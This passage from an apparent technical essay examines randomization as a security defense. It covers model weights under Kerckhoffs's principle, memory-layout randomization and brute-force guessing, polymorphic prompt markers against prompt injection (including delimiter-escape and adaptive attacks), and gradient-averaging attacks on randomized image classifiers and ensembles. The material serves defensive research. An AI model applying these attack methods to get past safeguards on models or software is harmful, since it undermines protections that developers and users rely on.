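Publishing the method helped the attackers, but a sound shuffle would have stayed secure even with its method public. The flaw was that the program chose its seed from a small set, which outsiders could narrow down by checking the time. If a patrol scheduler had the same flaw, an attacker could watch a few days' deployments, recover the seed and predict the rest. The police would be as exposed as if someone had leaked every draw, but would still believe that their schedule was random.

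Attackers can also learn the draw by watching the roads, since a checkpoint is visible once officers set it up. Someone who can do this and strike the same morning doesn't need to predict where the checkpoints will be. ARMOR's model leaves this out, because its attacker knows the probabilities but chooses a target without seeing the day's deployment. An and colleagues list real-time surveillance among the problems for future work. Moving checkpoints during the day, as the Los Angeles police did, limits how long a sighting stays useful.

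### Why model weights are not a key

Petitcolas draws from Kerckhoffs the general rule that any secret is a possible source of failure, so a system should have as few secrets as possible and they should be easy to replace. A new patrol schedule can be drawn in moments, but replacing an AI model's weights, which developers often keep secret, requires more training and another round of tests. All copies of a released version share the same weights, so a single theft exposes every copy. In this respect, weights are less like a key than like the French army's codebook, which many people shared and which Kerckhoffs assumed the enemy would sooner or later capture.

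A model also reveals a sample of its policy with each answer, whereas an enemy can collect many messages in a good cipher without learning the key. Yin and colleagues trained an attacker against two GPT-5.6 models, and it found instructions the models would wrongly obey even though it saw only their answers.

Even replacing a model's weights may not help much, whereas replacing a key makes the old one useless. Yin and colleagues' attacker, trained on one version of Muse-Spark, still usually beat the next, presumably because the two versions shared many errors.

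Language models have something like a secret draw, because they usually choose their words partly at random. But obeying a planted instruction is always an error, even if it happens rarely, so hiding the draw doesn't help. If a model obeys in 5 percent of independent attempts, an attacker who can try 20 times has about a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once, without predicting any single answer.

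Kerckhoffs's principle therefore gives developers a good reason to test a model as if attackers had its weights, but only a weak reason to publish them. A cipher is safe to publish because its key stays secret and its users can change it, whereas published weights give every attacker an exact copy of the model to practice on, with no limit on queries, and the developer can't take the copies back. Publishing the weights can also help the developer, because outside researchers can study the model as closely as attackers can and may find errors the developer missed. Kerckhoffs hoped for a similar benefit when he argued that officers who learned to break ciphers would stop making the mistakes that give good ones away. But the developer can correct an error only in the next version of the model, and anyone still running the old copy keeps the error.

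## Software that changes its memory layout

Every copy of a released AI model has the same weights, so an attack that works on one copy should work on the others. Ordinary software had this problem first. If a million computers run identical copies of a flawed web server, an attacker can develop one attack on a private copy and use it on all of them. Security researchers call this a monoculture, after the practice of growing a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. Worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, spread easily in a monoculture because they rely on the same prepared attack working on each new computer.

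Writing a different program for every computer would cost far too much. Operating systems instead vary where the parts of a program sit in memory, a detail that attackers rely on and users never notice.

### Guessing a secret position

A running program keeps its code and data in memory, where every location has a numbered address. Some flaws let an attacker overwrite part of that memory and redirect the program to an address the attacker chooses. The attacker must still know the address of some useful code. If every copy of the program puts its code in the same place, the attacker needs to find that address only once.

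Address-space layout randomization makes that address secret. When a program starts, the operating system shifts its code and data by random amounts. The method can be public, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires, because only the amounts are secret. An attack that uses a wrong address usually just crashes the program.

The protection depends on how many positions are possible. With $n$ bits of randomness there are $N = 2^n$ equally likely positions, so 16 bits give 65,536. If the layout stays fixed, an attacker can try the positions one after another without repeating any. The right one is equally likely to come up at any point, so the average number of tries is

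$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} t = \frac{N+1}{2} \approx 32{,}768$$

If the defender instead draws a new layout after every try, a failed guess no longer rules out any layout. Each try succeeds with probability $1/N$, so the attacker needs $N$ tries on average, or 65,536. This only doubles the attacker's work, as one extra bit of randomness would, and changing the layout more than once per try would not increase it further.

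### An attack that took under four minutes

Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, tested this on Apache, a widely used web server. They ran it on Linux with PaX, an add-on that randomized memory layouts. The version they used had no known flaw of the right kind, so they added one modeled on a real flaw in an Oracle product. Each wrong guess crashed only the process handling the connection, and Apache replaced that process with another that had the same layout.

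In ten trials, the attack took between 29 and 810 seconds to gain control of the server, with an average of 216. The attacking computer was on the same local network, and Apache could run 150 processes at once, so an attack over the internet would probably have taken longer, but it would have needed the same number of guesses.

The table scales the 216-second average to other amounts of randomness:

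| Bits | Average tries, fixed layout | Average tries, new layout each time | Time at the measured rate, fixed layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 32,768 | 65,536 | 3.6 minutes |
| 20 | 524,288 | about 1 million | 58 minutes |
| 28 | 134 million | 268 million | 10 days |
| 40 | 550 billion | 1.1 trillion | 115 years |

The computers of the time mostly used 32-bit addresses, which left room for at most about 20 random bits while a program was running. Shacham and colleagues recommended moving to 64-bit machines, where they expected at least 40. Actual systems have often used fewer. *Cybersecurity through Entropy Injection* (2025) lists 28 bits for the position of shared code libraries on 64-bit Linux, 19 on Windows 10 and 16 on macOS. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, had at most nine bits, or 512 positions, for one important part of its layout, according to *Exploiting Interfaces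 of Secure Encrypted Virtual Machines* (2020). However, a wrong guess in the kernel can crash the whole machine, which makes a failed attack easy to notice.

### Why crashes help the defender

Crashes can limit how many guesses an attacker gets. With $N$ equally likely layouts, an attacker who gets $k$ guesses succeeds with probability $k/N$ if the layout is fixed and $1-(1-1/N)^k$ if it changes after every guess. These probabilities are almost equal when $k$ is small compared with $N$. With 16 bits of randomness and 100 guesses, both are about 0.15 percent. A defender who can stop the attack that early gains almost nothing from also changing the layout.

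The developers of PaX recommended combining it with a program that watches for crashes. Shacham and colleagues doubted that this would work with only 16 bits. A human administrator could hardly diagnose the problem in 216 seconds. If the watcher shut the server down automatically, anyone able to cause crashes could keep the site offline. Reports from 2000 put Amazon's losses from downtime at about \$180,000 an hour. If the watcher blocked the source of the crashes, an attacker could send each guess from a different hijacked computer.

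An attacker could also stay below the alarm's threshold. If the alarm triggers at ten crashes a minute, the attacker can make nine guesses a minute and still find a 16-bit position in about two and a half days on average. With 40 bits, the same pace would take more than 100,000 years. The alarm therefore becomes useful once there are enough bits that guessing below the threshold would take too long to be practical.

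A worm has an easier task, because it doesn't need to take over any particular computer. If it made a single guess on each of a million servers with 16-bit randomization, it would get into about 15 of them. Shacham and colleagues concluded that on 32-bit machines, randomization of this kind would do little more than slightly slow worms.

### Moving target defense and leaks

Layout randomization is an example of moving target defense, which means changing a system repeatedly so that what an attacker learns about it soon goes out of date. Defenders can change a program's memory addresses, network address or other settings, or switch between variants of the whole program. For example, a compiler can arrange the functions in a different order each time it builds the program, which Shacham and colleagues estimated would add 10 to 12 bits of randomness. But rebuilding a system's standard libraries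 takes a long time, so administrators would seldom do it, and any user of the machine could look up the new order.

*Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense* (2019), a survey of the field, divides the methods into shuffling, diversity and redundancy, where redundancy means keeping spare components that do the same job. According to the survey, redundancy without diversity can help attackers by giving them more ways in. Ten identical servers keep a website running if one fails, but they all share the same flaws.

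Secret layouts can also fail when a flaw makes a program reveal one of its addresses. PaX shifts everything in an area of memory by the same amount, so one leaked address reveals the whole area's layout, and the attacker needs one try instead of 32,768. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) notes that schemes that move smaller blocks separately don't have this weakness. Frequent layout changes help more against leaks than against guessing, because a leaked address is useless once the layout changes.

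Designers can also overestimate how much an attacker has to guess. Earlier attacks on PaX had to find two positions, which meant guessing 40 bits if the attacker guessed both at once. Shacham and colleagues found an attack that needed only one of them, or 16 bits. They discovered this by building a real attack. A simulation tests a defense only against attackers the designers thought of, so it might have assumed that every attacker needs both positions. *A Survey of Moving Target Defenses for Network Security* (2019) accordingly sorts defenses by maturity, from mathematical analysis and simulation to emulated networks and commercial products.

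### Prompts with changing boundaries

Developers have tried the same idea on language-model assistants. *ADA* (2025) regularly replaces the cloud infrastructure that AI systems run on. This may remove an intruder from a server, but the model on the new server would still follow any instructions that an attacker had planted. Other methods change what the model reads.

Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025) proposed "polymorphic prompt assembling" in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*. Their assistant summarizes a user's text. In the prompt, the developer tells the model that the text lies between two markers and that it should ignore any instructions inside them. If the markers are always curly brackets, an attacker can include a closing bracket so that whatever follows it seems to come from the developer. The polymorphic version draws a new pair of markers from a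 list of 84 for each request.

Suppose the list has $n$ pairs and the attacker knows them all. A correct guess gets through, and a wrong guess still gets through with average probability $q$, because models sometimes obey instructions even inside intact markers. The attack then succeeds with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,q$$

With 84 pairs and $q$ at 5 percent, $P$ is about 6.1 percent. An endless supply of markers would lower $P$ only to 5 percent, while cutting $q$ to 1 percent with the same 84 pairs would lower it to 2.2 percent. Once the list has a few dozen pairs, the model's errors matter more than the attacker's chance of guessing the marker.

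This differs from memory layouts, where a wrong guess almost never works. A failed injection also doesn't crash anything. The assistant writes its summary as usual, so the developer may get no warning that somebody is trying one wording after another.

Wang and colleagues tested the defense with 1,200 attack texts, each sent five times to four models. The attacks' success rates were low, at 1.8 percent against GPT-3.5, 1.9 percent against GPT-4, 4.3 percent against DeepSeek-V3 and 8.2 percent against Llama 3.3. Assembling the prompt took only 0.06 milliseconds, whereas filters that use a language model need 100 to 500.

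However, the attack texts were fixed, and Wang and colleagues left adaptive attacks to future work. Tests with fixed texts that don't try to guess the markers can't show whether changing the markers helps. The low rates may come mostly from well-chosen markers and a well-worded prompt. In a separate test on GPT-3.5, five ways of describing the boundary to the model gave success rates from 21 to 95 percent with the same list of markers. An adaptive attacker could search for wordings that work whatever the markers are.

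If the model repeats a marker in its answer, an attacker can reuse it whenever the program draws the same pair. To prevent this, Dorzhiev and Liu (2026), in *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, used the time, a session number and a random number to generate new markers for every request. Under both schemes, the model repeated its markers every time an attack text told it to, but a marker leaked under the new scheme was useless for the next request.

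The other results are mixed. One attack, which combined disguised spelling with a false sense of urgency, succeeded against Llama 3.3 in 88 of 100 attempts with the old markers and 38 of 100 with the new ones. Against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the same attack's successes fell from 45 to 38, which could easily be chance. The attack text was fixed and didn't depend on knowing the markers, so the improvement on Llama probably didn't come from unpredictability. The new markers may have been clearer to the model.

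*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defense setups against an attacker that revised its attempts over hundreds of rounds to make the assistant reveal secrets. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Polymorphic prompts may also be vulnerable, because they rely on the model to respect the markers. The only defense that didn't fail was ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it, which let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. This check stays the same from one request to the next, so its success didn't depend on unpredictability.

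### Rotating settings and models

A defender can also vary the model's settings or the model itself. Chen (2023), in *Jailbreaker in Jail*, drew answers from several chatbots and filtered out the unsafe and unhelpful ones. The jailbreak success rate fell from 37.5 percent to zero. The filter may account for much of the drop, since it would also have removed unsafe answers from a single chatbot.

In *FlexLLM*, Chen, Guo and Yan (2024) kept one model but varied its system prompt and the settings that control how randomly it picks each word. Across five small open models and four kinds of jailbreak, the largest improvement cut the attack success rate from 74 percent to zero, and the method beat six other defenses on three of the models. But they had first tested which settings resisted attack, then favored those. Part of the gain therefore came from avoiding vulnerable settings, which a developer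 could do with a fixed prompt and fixed settings.

Rotating models helps only if they have different weaknesses. Suppose one attack always works on model A and never on model B, while another does the reverse. If a developer always uses the same model, an attacker who knows which one it is will succeed every time. Choosing a model at random for each request halves the attacker's success rate, as in matching pennies. Rotation doesn't reduce the success rate of an attack that always works on both models.

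Rotating between models can even make attacks more likely to succeed. If the attacker's best attack works 2 percent of the time on one model and 30 percent on another, using each model half the time gives the attack a 16 percent success rate. The developer would do better to use the first model every time.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) recommends using different model families in systems where AI agents pass messages to each other, because an attack on one family may not work on another. Shared errors between models limit how much this can help. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a comparison of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, they would agree about a third of the time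 on a question with four options. Larger and more accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

Attacks carry over between models, as ordinary mistakes do. Yin and colleagues' attacker, for instance, succeeded against other companies' models that it had never trained on. One reason may be that developers often train small models to imitate large ones (distillation). *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) argues that this passes a large model's weaknesses on to its imitators. It proposes measuring diversity by how differently models can fail under attack, so two models with different names and designs may count as one.

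Rotation also requires more testing. A correct program does the same thing wherever it is loaded in memory, so its test results remain valid after the layout changes, but changing a language model's prompt or settings can change its answers. Dorzhiev and Liu found no loss of quality on 100 harmless requests, but that is a small sample. Five models, ten prompts and twenty settings make 1,000 combinations, any of which might have its own weakness. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) found prompt defenses that worked on particular models and concluded that developers have to validate them separately for each model.

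Diversification hides an error and slows its reuse but doesn't remove the error. Shacham and colleagues note that existing tools for preventing memory overwrites would have stopped their attack even without randomization. Hiding the error is still useful while nobody has found or corrected it, especially if failed attacks alert the defender. To randomize the layout, the operating system needs only a routine that draws new random numbers when a program starts, and it doesn't need goals.

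## Image classifiers defended by noise and by voting

Researchers tried unpredictability on image classifiers years before they tried it on language-model prompts. An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as cat or truck. The task is narrow enough that researchers can measure precisely how well a defense works. They added random noise to the picture or the network, and they combined several classifiers. Most of the early gains disappeared once attackers took the defense into account.

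### Small changes that cause errors

An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has changed slightly to make a classifier err. Let $x$ be the original image, $c^*(x)$ its true class and $c$ the classifier. The altered image $x'$ must satisfy

$$D(x, x') \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad c(x') \neq c^*(x)$$

where $D$ measures the distance between the images and $\epsilon$ is small enough that they look alike. A common limit lets the attacker change every color value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, tested an ordinary classifier under this limit on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. It got 88 percent of the unaltered pictures right and none of the attacked ones.

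Attackers usually find these changes with the network's gradient, which shows whether slightly raising or lowering each color value in the picture would increase the classifier's error. The attacker changes the values a little in those directions, computes the gradient again and repeats, always staying within the limit.

### Averaging over the noise

Several defenses published in 2018 randomized the classifier's behavior to make the gradient less useful to attackers. One resized each picture to between 299 and 330 pixels a side and placed it at a random position in a slightly larger frame, which gives about 12,500 possible versions of every picture. Another switched off some of the network's internal units at random on each run. Either way, a step that worked on one run might have no effect on the next. The resizing defense's developers reported that the classifier kept 32.8 percent accuracy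 against their strongest attack, and they thought it computationally impossible to attack many more versions at once.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed that an attacker doesn't need to predict the version. At every step, the attacker runs the defense $k$ times and averages the gradients:

$$g = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla \ell\big(f(t_i(x')),\, y\big)$$

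Here $t_i$ is the $i$-th random draw, $f$ is the network, $y$ is the true class and $\ell$ measures the error. Averaging keeps what the versions have in common and shrinks the random part in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$, to about a third of its size with ten draws.

This attack cut the accuracy of the resizing defense from 32.8 percent to zero. Athalye and colleagues got the same result when they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong all ten times out of ten. Against the defense that switched off units, ten random draws per step were enough to bring accuracy to zero. Both classifiers still had repeatable errors, which the noise had only made harder to find.

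The two were among nine defenses that one machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven of the nine worked mainly by making the gradient useless, through randomness or other means, and the new attacks defeated six of them completely and one partly. Adversarial training, in which a classifier is trained on attacked pictures, held up better. It kept 47 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the usual limit, which is far from secure but was the best result among the defenses tested on CIFAR-10 at that limit.

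Researchers now expect developers to test a defense against attacks designed for it, but noise still misleads those developers. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that most of the apparent robustness of defenses based on random noise often comes from gradients that attackers cannot use. Many developers had relied on five warning signs from the 2018 work, such as random guessing that finds errors the gradient attack misses, but a defense can have the problem without showing any of these signs. The language-model defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked robust until the attacker adapted.

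### When voting helps

Voting among several classifiers reduces errors only if they fail on different pictures. Suppose three models each fail on 10 percent of pictures, and count the group as failing whenever at least two are wrong. If each model fails independently with probability $q$, the group fails with probability

$$3q^2(1-q) + q^3 = 3q^2 - 2q^3$$

which is 2.8 percent when $q$ is 10 percent. The result depends heavily on how the errors overlap:

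| Overlap among the three models' errors | Group fails |
|---|---|
| No two models fail on the same picture | 0% |
| Errors are independent | 2.8% |
| All three fail together on 5% of pictures and otherwise independently | 5.8% |
| All three always fail together | 10% |
| Every error is common to exactly two models | 15% |

For voting to help, each model must also be right more than half the time. If an attack makes each of three models fail 60 percent of the time, independently, the majority vote fails 65 percent of the time.

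An attacker looks for a single change that fools two models at once, so independent errors on ordinary pictures guarantee little protection. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested three combined defenses against such an attacker. Two had parts designed to complement each other, and the third combined three independent defenses. An attacker who took the whole combination into account needed only small changes to beat all three combinations, and to beat each part separately.

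### Training models to differ

Later ensembles used training methods meant to reduce transfer, the tendency of an attack built for one model to work on others. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) reviews several. One method pushes the models' gradients to point in different directions, another makes the models differ in which wrong answers they rate as most likely, and a third runs them at very low numerical precision. Stronger attacks broke all three. A more recent method, DVERGE, trains each model against the fragile visual features that the others rely on.

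Dbouk and Shanbhag tested three published DVERGE models. When they built an attack for one model and tried it on another, the second model was right about 87 percent of the time, which suggests that the models have very different weaknesses. But each model failed completely against attacks built for it, and a single change to a picture could often fool several models at once. When the researchers searched for such changes, the three models' average accuracy fell to 15 percent, so each attacked picture fooled about 2.5 of them on average. A low rate of transfer is therefore weak evidence that a group of models can withstand an attacker who targets all of them.

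Making the models' gradients differ can cause a test to overstate their robustness. If the gradients point in opposite directions, they partly cancel when an attacker averages them, and the attack stalls even though the models still make errors.

Voting can still improve robustness when every member of the ensemble is adversarially trained. In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) report that one such ensemble, MRBoost, was more robust than a single model of the same design but used about four times as much computing power. A larger single model with adversarial training matched MRBoost using the same amount of computing power, so a developer may do as well with one bigger model as with an ensemble.

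### A guarantee from noisy copies

Random noise can provide a mathematical guarantee if the classifier takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the same picture. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, describe how to do this with any classifier $f$:

1. Choose a noise level $\sigma$ and train $f$ on noisy pictures, so that it can still recognize them.
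2. Make a small batch of noisy copies of the new picture, adding random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every color value. The most common answer becomes the candidate class.
3. Classify a larger, fresh batch and count how often $f$ gives the candidate class.
4. From this count, calculate a lower bound $\underline{p}$ on the probability that $f$ gives this class to a noisy copy. If $\underline{p}$ is not above one half, give no answer.
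5. Otherwise, return the class with a certified radius of

$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(\underline{p})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5) = 0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.975) \approx 1.96$.

The majority answer is guaranteed to stay the same for every altered picture within distance $R$ of the original. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the color values, where each value ranges from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness).

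The proof considers the worst classifier that fits the count. An attacker who changes the picture by $\delta$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. This does most damage if the border between the classes is flat and directly across the attacker's path. Even then, the probability of the original class falls only to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p}) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right)$$

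This stays above one half as long as $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is less than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p})$. The proof assumes nothing about how $f$ works, so it covers networks far too large to analyze directly.

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and all 1,000 copies in the larger batch get the same answer. A class with true probability $p$ would come up 1,000 times in a row with probability $p^{1000}$. For 99.9 percent confidence, set this equal to 0.001:

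$$\underline{p} = 0.001^{1/1000} \approx 0.9931, \qquad R = 0.5 \times \Phi^{-1}(0.9931) \approx 0.5 \times 2.46 = 1.23$$

If ten of the 1,000 copies had disagreed, the bound would drop to about 0.976 and the radius to about 0.99. Taking more samples helps slowly, even when all of them agree:

| Copies, all agreeing | Lower bound on the probability | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 0.75 |
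| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues tested this defense on ImageNet, a large collection of full-size photographs. They used 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, and certifying one picture took 110 seconds. They certified correct answers within a radius of 0.5 for 49 percent of the test pictures, and within a radius of 2 for 19 percent. More noise extends the radius but makes pictures harder to recognize. The version with the most noise certified 12 percent of pictures at a radius of 3, but its ordinary accuracy was 44 percent, compared with 67 percent for the version with the least noise.

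### What the certificate leaves out

A radius of 1.23 is small. An attacker exceeds it by changing two color values from 0 to full brightness, which gives a distance of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. A common limit allows attackers to change each color value by up to 8 steps. Using that full allowance on a 224-by-224 color photograph gives a distance of about 12, ten times the certified radius. The certificate does not cover such attacks, even though people may not notice the change. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that the usual noise certifies only a sphere around the picture, and that researchers have extended the method to other shapes.

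The certificate also guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, so a wrong answer can be certified too. At 99.9 percent confidence, up to one certificate in a thousand may overstate the radius. The program declines to answer when the vote is close, so an attacker can make it decline often by altering pictures to bring the vote near a tie. That could be a successful attack on a system that has to act on every picture, such as one that reads road signs.

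### Can a random mixture beat every single classifier?

A developer can also keep several classifiers and draw one at random for each picture. Pinot and colleagues argue that this always helps in principle. They treat classification as a zero-sum game in which the defender picks a classifier and the attacker alters the pictures. Against a single classifier $h_1$, the attacker pushes nearby pictures across the border between classes. The defender's best reply is a second classifier, $h_2$, which draws the border elsewhere, but the attacker can then attack $h_2$. They proved that neither side can settle on one choice, and that a random draw between $h_1$ and $h_2$, with suitable probabilities, leaves the attacker worse off than $h_1$ alone does.

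In their small example, an attacker can change the answer on eight pictures. Adversarial training prevents five of these attacks but makes four new ones possible, so seven work. With an even mixture of two classifiers, two of the old attacks always work, six work half the time, and three new ones work half the time, so an average of 6.5 attacks succeed.

The proof assumes that the attacker incurs a small penalty for altering pictures and doesn't randomize. A 2021 follow-up by Meunier and colleagues removed the restrictions on the attacker's strategy, according to Dbouk and Shanbhag. On CIFAR-10, Pinot and colleagues' mixture scored 55 percent under attack, compared with 42 percent for a single classifier with adversarial training.

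The experimental gain didn't last. In their 2022 paper, Dbouk and Shanbhag showed that averaging gradients, which had defeated the random resizing, can fail against a mixture of two models. If one change fools the first model and a different change fools the second, the average may point between them and fool neither. Either change alone would have worked half the time. Their own attack goes through the models one by one, adjusts the change to fool each, and keeps the adjustment if it doesn't raise the mixture's average accuracy. The table gives results for one small network on CIFAR-10:

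| Defense | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single classifier with adversarial training | Standard gradient attack | 45.7% |
| Random mixture of two | Averaged gradients | 61.1% |
| Random mixture of two | One model at a time | 40.7% |

The mixture also did worse than the single classifier when tested with four other network designs and on three other image datasets. The best policy was to use the first model every time.

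Dbouk and Shanbhag then worked out exactly when mixing two given classifiers helps. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the shares of pictures on which an attacker can fool each one. Let $P$ be the share on which the attacker can fool either of them, but never both with the same change. Mixing beats the better classifier only if

$$P > |\eta_1 - \eta_2|$$

The best mixture is then an even split, and the attacker succeeds at a rate of $\tfrac12(\eta_1 + \eta_2 - P)$. For example, suppose the attacker can fool the first classifier on 50 percent of pictures and the second on 60 percent. If $P$ is 30 percent, mixing lowers the attacker's success rate from 50 percent, the rate against the first classifier alone, to 40 percent. If $P$ is 5 percent, mixing raises it to 52.5 percent, so the defender should always use the first classifier.

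Pinot and colleagues' second classifier failed on every picture when attacked directly. Given the first classifier's failure rate of 54.3 percent in the table, $P$ would have to exceed 45.7 percent. Then, on more than five-sixths of the pictures where the first classifier can be fooled, no single change could fool both. This is unlikely because attacks transfer easily between models.

The two theoretical results are compatible. Pinot and colleagues proved that a suitable second classifier exists if the defender can choose any classifier and the attacker is penalized for each alteration. The later condition applies to two classifiers that are already trained, against an attacker who faces no such penalty. Developers have to train the second classifier, and the proof that one exists doesn't provide a method. Dbouk and Shanbhag proposed a training method, BARRE, whose mixtures roughly matched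 voting ensembles and single models with adversarial training. They claim an advantage in computation, since a mixture runs only one small model per picture.

### Persistent attackers

Randomness can also make a classifier easier to beat. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) consider an attacker who submits the same altered picture repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. A classifier that is right with probability $p$ each time is right $N$ times in a row with probability only $p^N$, so the attacker's chances grow with every try, as they do against a language model that occasionally obeys planted text. They call this the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. A classifier that reuses the same noise every time gives the same answer every time, so repetition doesn't help the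 attacker.

This advantage depends on the attacker having to reuse one picture. If a classifier with fixed noise misclassifies 1 percent of attacked pictures, an attacker who can try 100 different ones has about a 63 percent chance of finding one that works, and that picture will then work every time.

Lucas and colleagues also tested whether fixing the noise makes a classifier less robust to begin with. It made almost no difference for randomized smoothing once the vote included about five copies, or for a second defense that adds noise and then nudges the picture toward patterns the network has learned. The third defense, DiffPure, adds noise and removes it with an image-generating model. Its accuracy under attack was 88 percent with fresh noise but only 67 percent with a single fixed pattern. Alternating between two patterns raised this to 83 percent, and three patterns matched fresh noise.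 Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from removing the noise. That is fair, but the 21-point drop means that some variation did help against the attack they used.

*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that a developer can replace a classifier that adds random noise with a deterministic one built from a fixed set of noise draws, and keep nearly the same robustness. The number of draws needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible attacks. However, fixing the noise in randomized smoothing invalidates its certificate, because an attacker who knows the noise can design a change to the image that exploits it. Still, Lucas and colleagues' attacks did no better when the attacker knew the noise.

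Fixed behavior is also easier to check. With a deterministic classifier, an evaluator can search a small slice of the possible changes point by point to see whether a gradient attack missed anything. Lucas and colleagues did this for a deterministic defense that other researchers had already broken. Of the vulnerable pictures that any of their search methods found, a single run of the gradient attack found 63 percent and the point-by-point search found 95 percent. On an undefended network the figures were 92 and 98 percent, so the defense had mainly made errors harder for the gradient attack to find. Random answers would have made this comparison much harder, so Lucas and colleagues recommend that developers who publish a randomized defense also test a version with the randomness fixed.

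## Bidding programs that learn during play

Some AI systems keep learning during use, unlike a classifier that adds random noise to each picture but has a frozen policy. For example, a program may bid for the same advertising space thousands of times and adjust its bids based on the results. Its opponents are rival bidders and the seller, who may set a reserve price, the lowest price the seller will accept.

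### The Hedge algorithm

Suppose the program can choose among $N$ possible bids. After each auction it learns the lowest bid that would have won, so it can work out what every bid would have earned. Hedge, a method from the 1990s, gives each bid a weight that grows with its past earnings. If $U_{t-1}(a)$ is the total that bid $a$ would have earned before round $t$, Hedge picks it with probability

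$$p_t(a) = \frac{e^{\eta U_{t-1}(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\eta U_{t-1}(b)}}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. This amounts to multiplying each weight by $e^{\eta u}$ after a round in which the bid would have earned $u$.

In the example below, the space is worth 1 to the program, and the winner pays its own bid. The learning rate is set so that a payoff of 1 would double a weight. The highest rival bids are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1.

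| After round | Total payoffs of bids 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | Weights | Probabilities for the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0.6, 0.4 | 1, 1.52, 1.32 | 26%, 40%, 34% |
| 2 | 0, 0.6, 0.8 | 1, 1.52, 1.74 | 23%, 36%, 41% |
| 3 | 0.8, 1.2, 1.2 | 1.74, 2.30, 2.30 | 27%, 36%, 36% |

For payoffs between 0 and 1 and a learning rate of $\sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$, *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) gives the standard bound on regret over $T$ rounds:

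$$R_T \le \sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}}$$

With 10 possible bids and 10,000 rounds, Hedge's bound is about 107, or 0.011 per round. The program therefore earns on average almost as much as the best single bid would have, whatever the other bidders and the seller do. For regret matching, the rule behind the poker programs, the bound is 316. Hedge's advantage grows with the number of possible bids, because its bound depends only on the logarithm of that number. No algorithm can improve on the general form of Hedge's bound, according to *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018).

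### Why the program must randomize

A simpler program might always pick the bid with the highest total payoff so far. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, explains that this works best when payoffs come from an unchanging random process, but that every deterministic learner fails against an adversary. The adversary can calculate the learner's next action and set its payoff to 0 and every other action's payoff to 1. After 10,000 rounds with ten actions, the learner has earned nothing. It has chosen at least one action no more than 1,000 times, so always choosing that action would have earned at least 9,000.

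An adversary who knows Hedge's weights still can't do this, because the draw stays secret, as with the airport patrols.

### Learning from the chosen bid only

In some auctions, a bidder learns only whether it won and what it paid. EXP3, a version of Hedge for this case, estimates the missing payoffs. When it picks an action that had probability $p$ and earns $u$, it records $u/p$ for that action and 0 for the others. For example, if an action has probability 0.1 and earns 0.5, EXP3 records 5 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.5. The estimates are right on average but vary widely when $p$ is small, so EXP3 also tries every action at random from time to time.

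The missing information makes learning much slower. Hartline gives a regret bound of $2.63\sqrt{TN\ln N}$ for $N$ actions and $T$ rounds. With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 1,260, or 0.126 per round. The program would need about a million rounds to reduce the per-round bound to 0.013.

### Adaptation without a plan

Hedge and EXP3 change their behavior after release, but they are still bounded systems. The developer fixes the actions and the update rule in advance, and the program carries only a total for each action from one round to the next. It doesn't accept a worse result in one round to influence what a rival will do later.

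When a program changes during use, its earlier test results no longer apply. Hedge's regret bound partly makes up for this because it holds for every possible sequence of payoffs. But the bound compares the program only with making the same bid every time, so if all ten bids are bad, a program with low regret will also do badly.

### Policy regret

The guarantee has a more serious gap when opponents adapt. Regret is calculated as if the opponent's past moves were fixed, but a different bid might have changed those moves.

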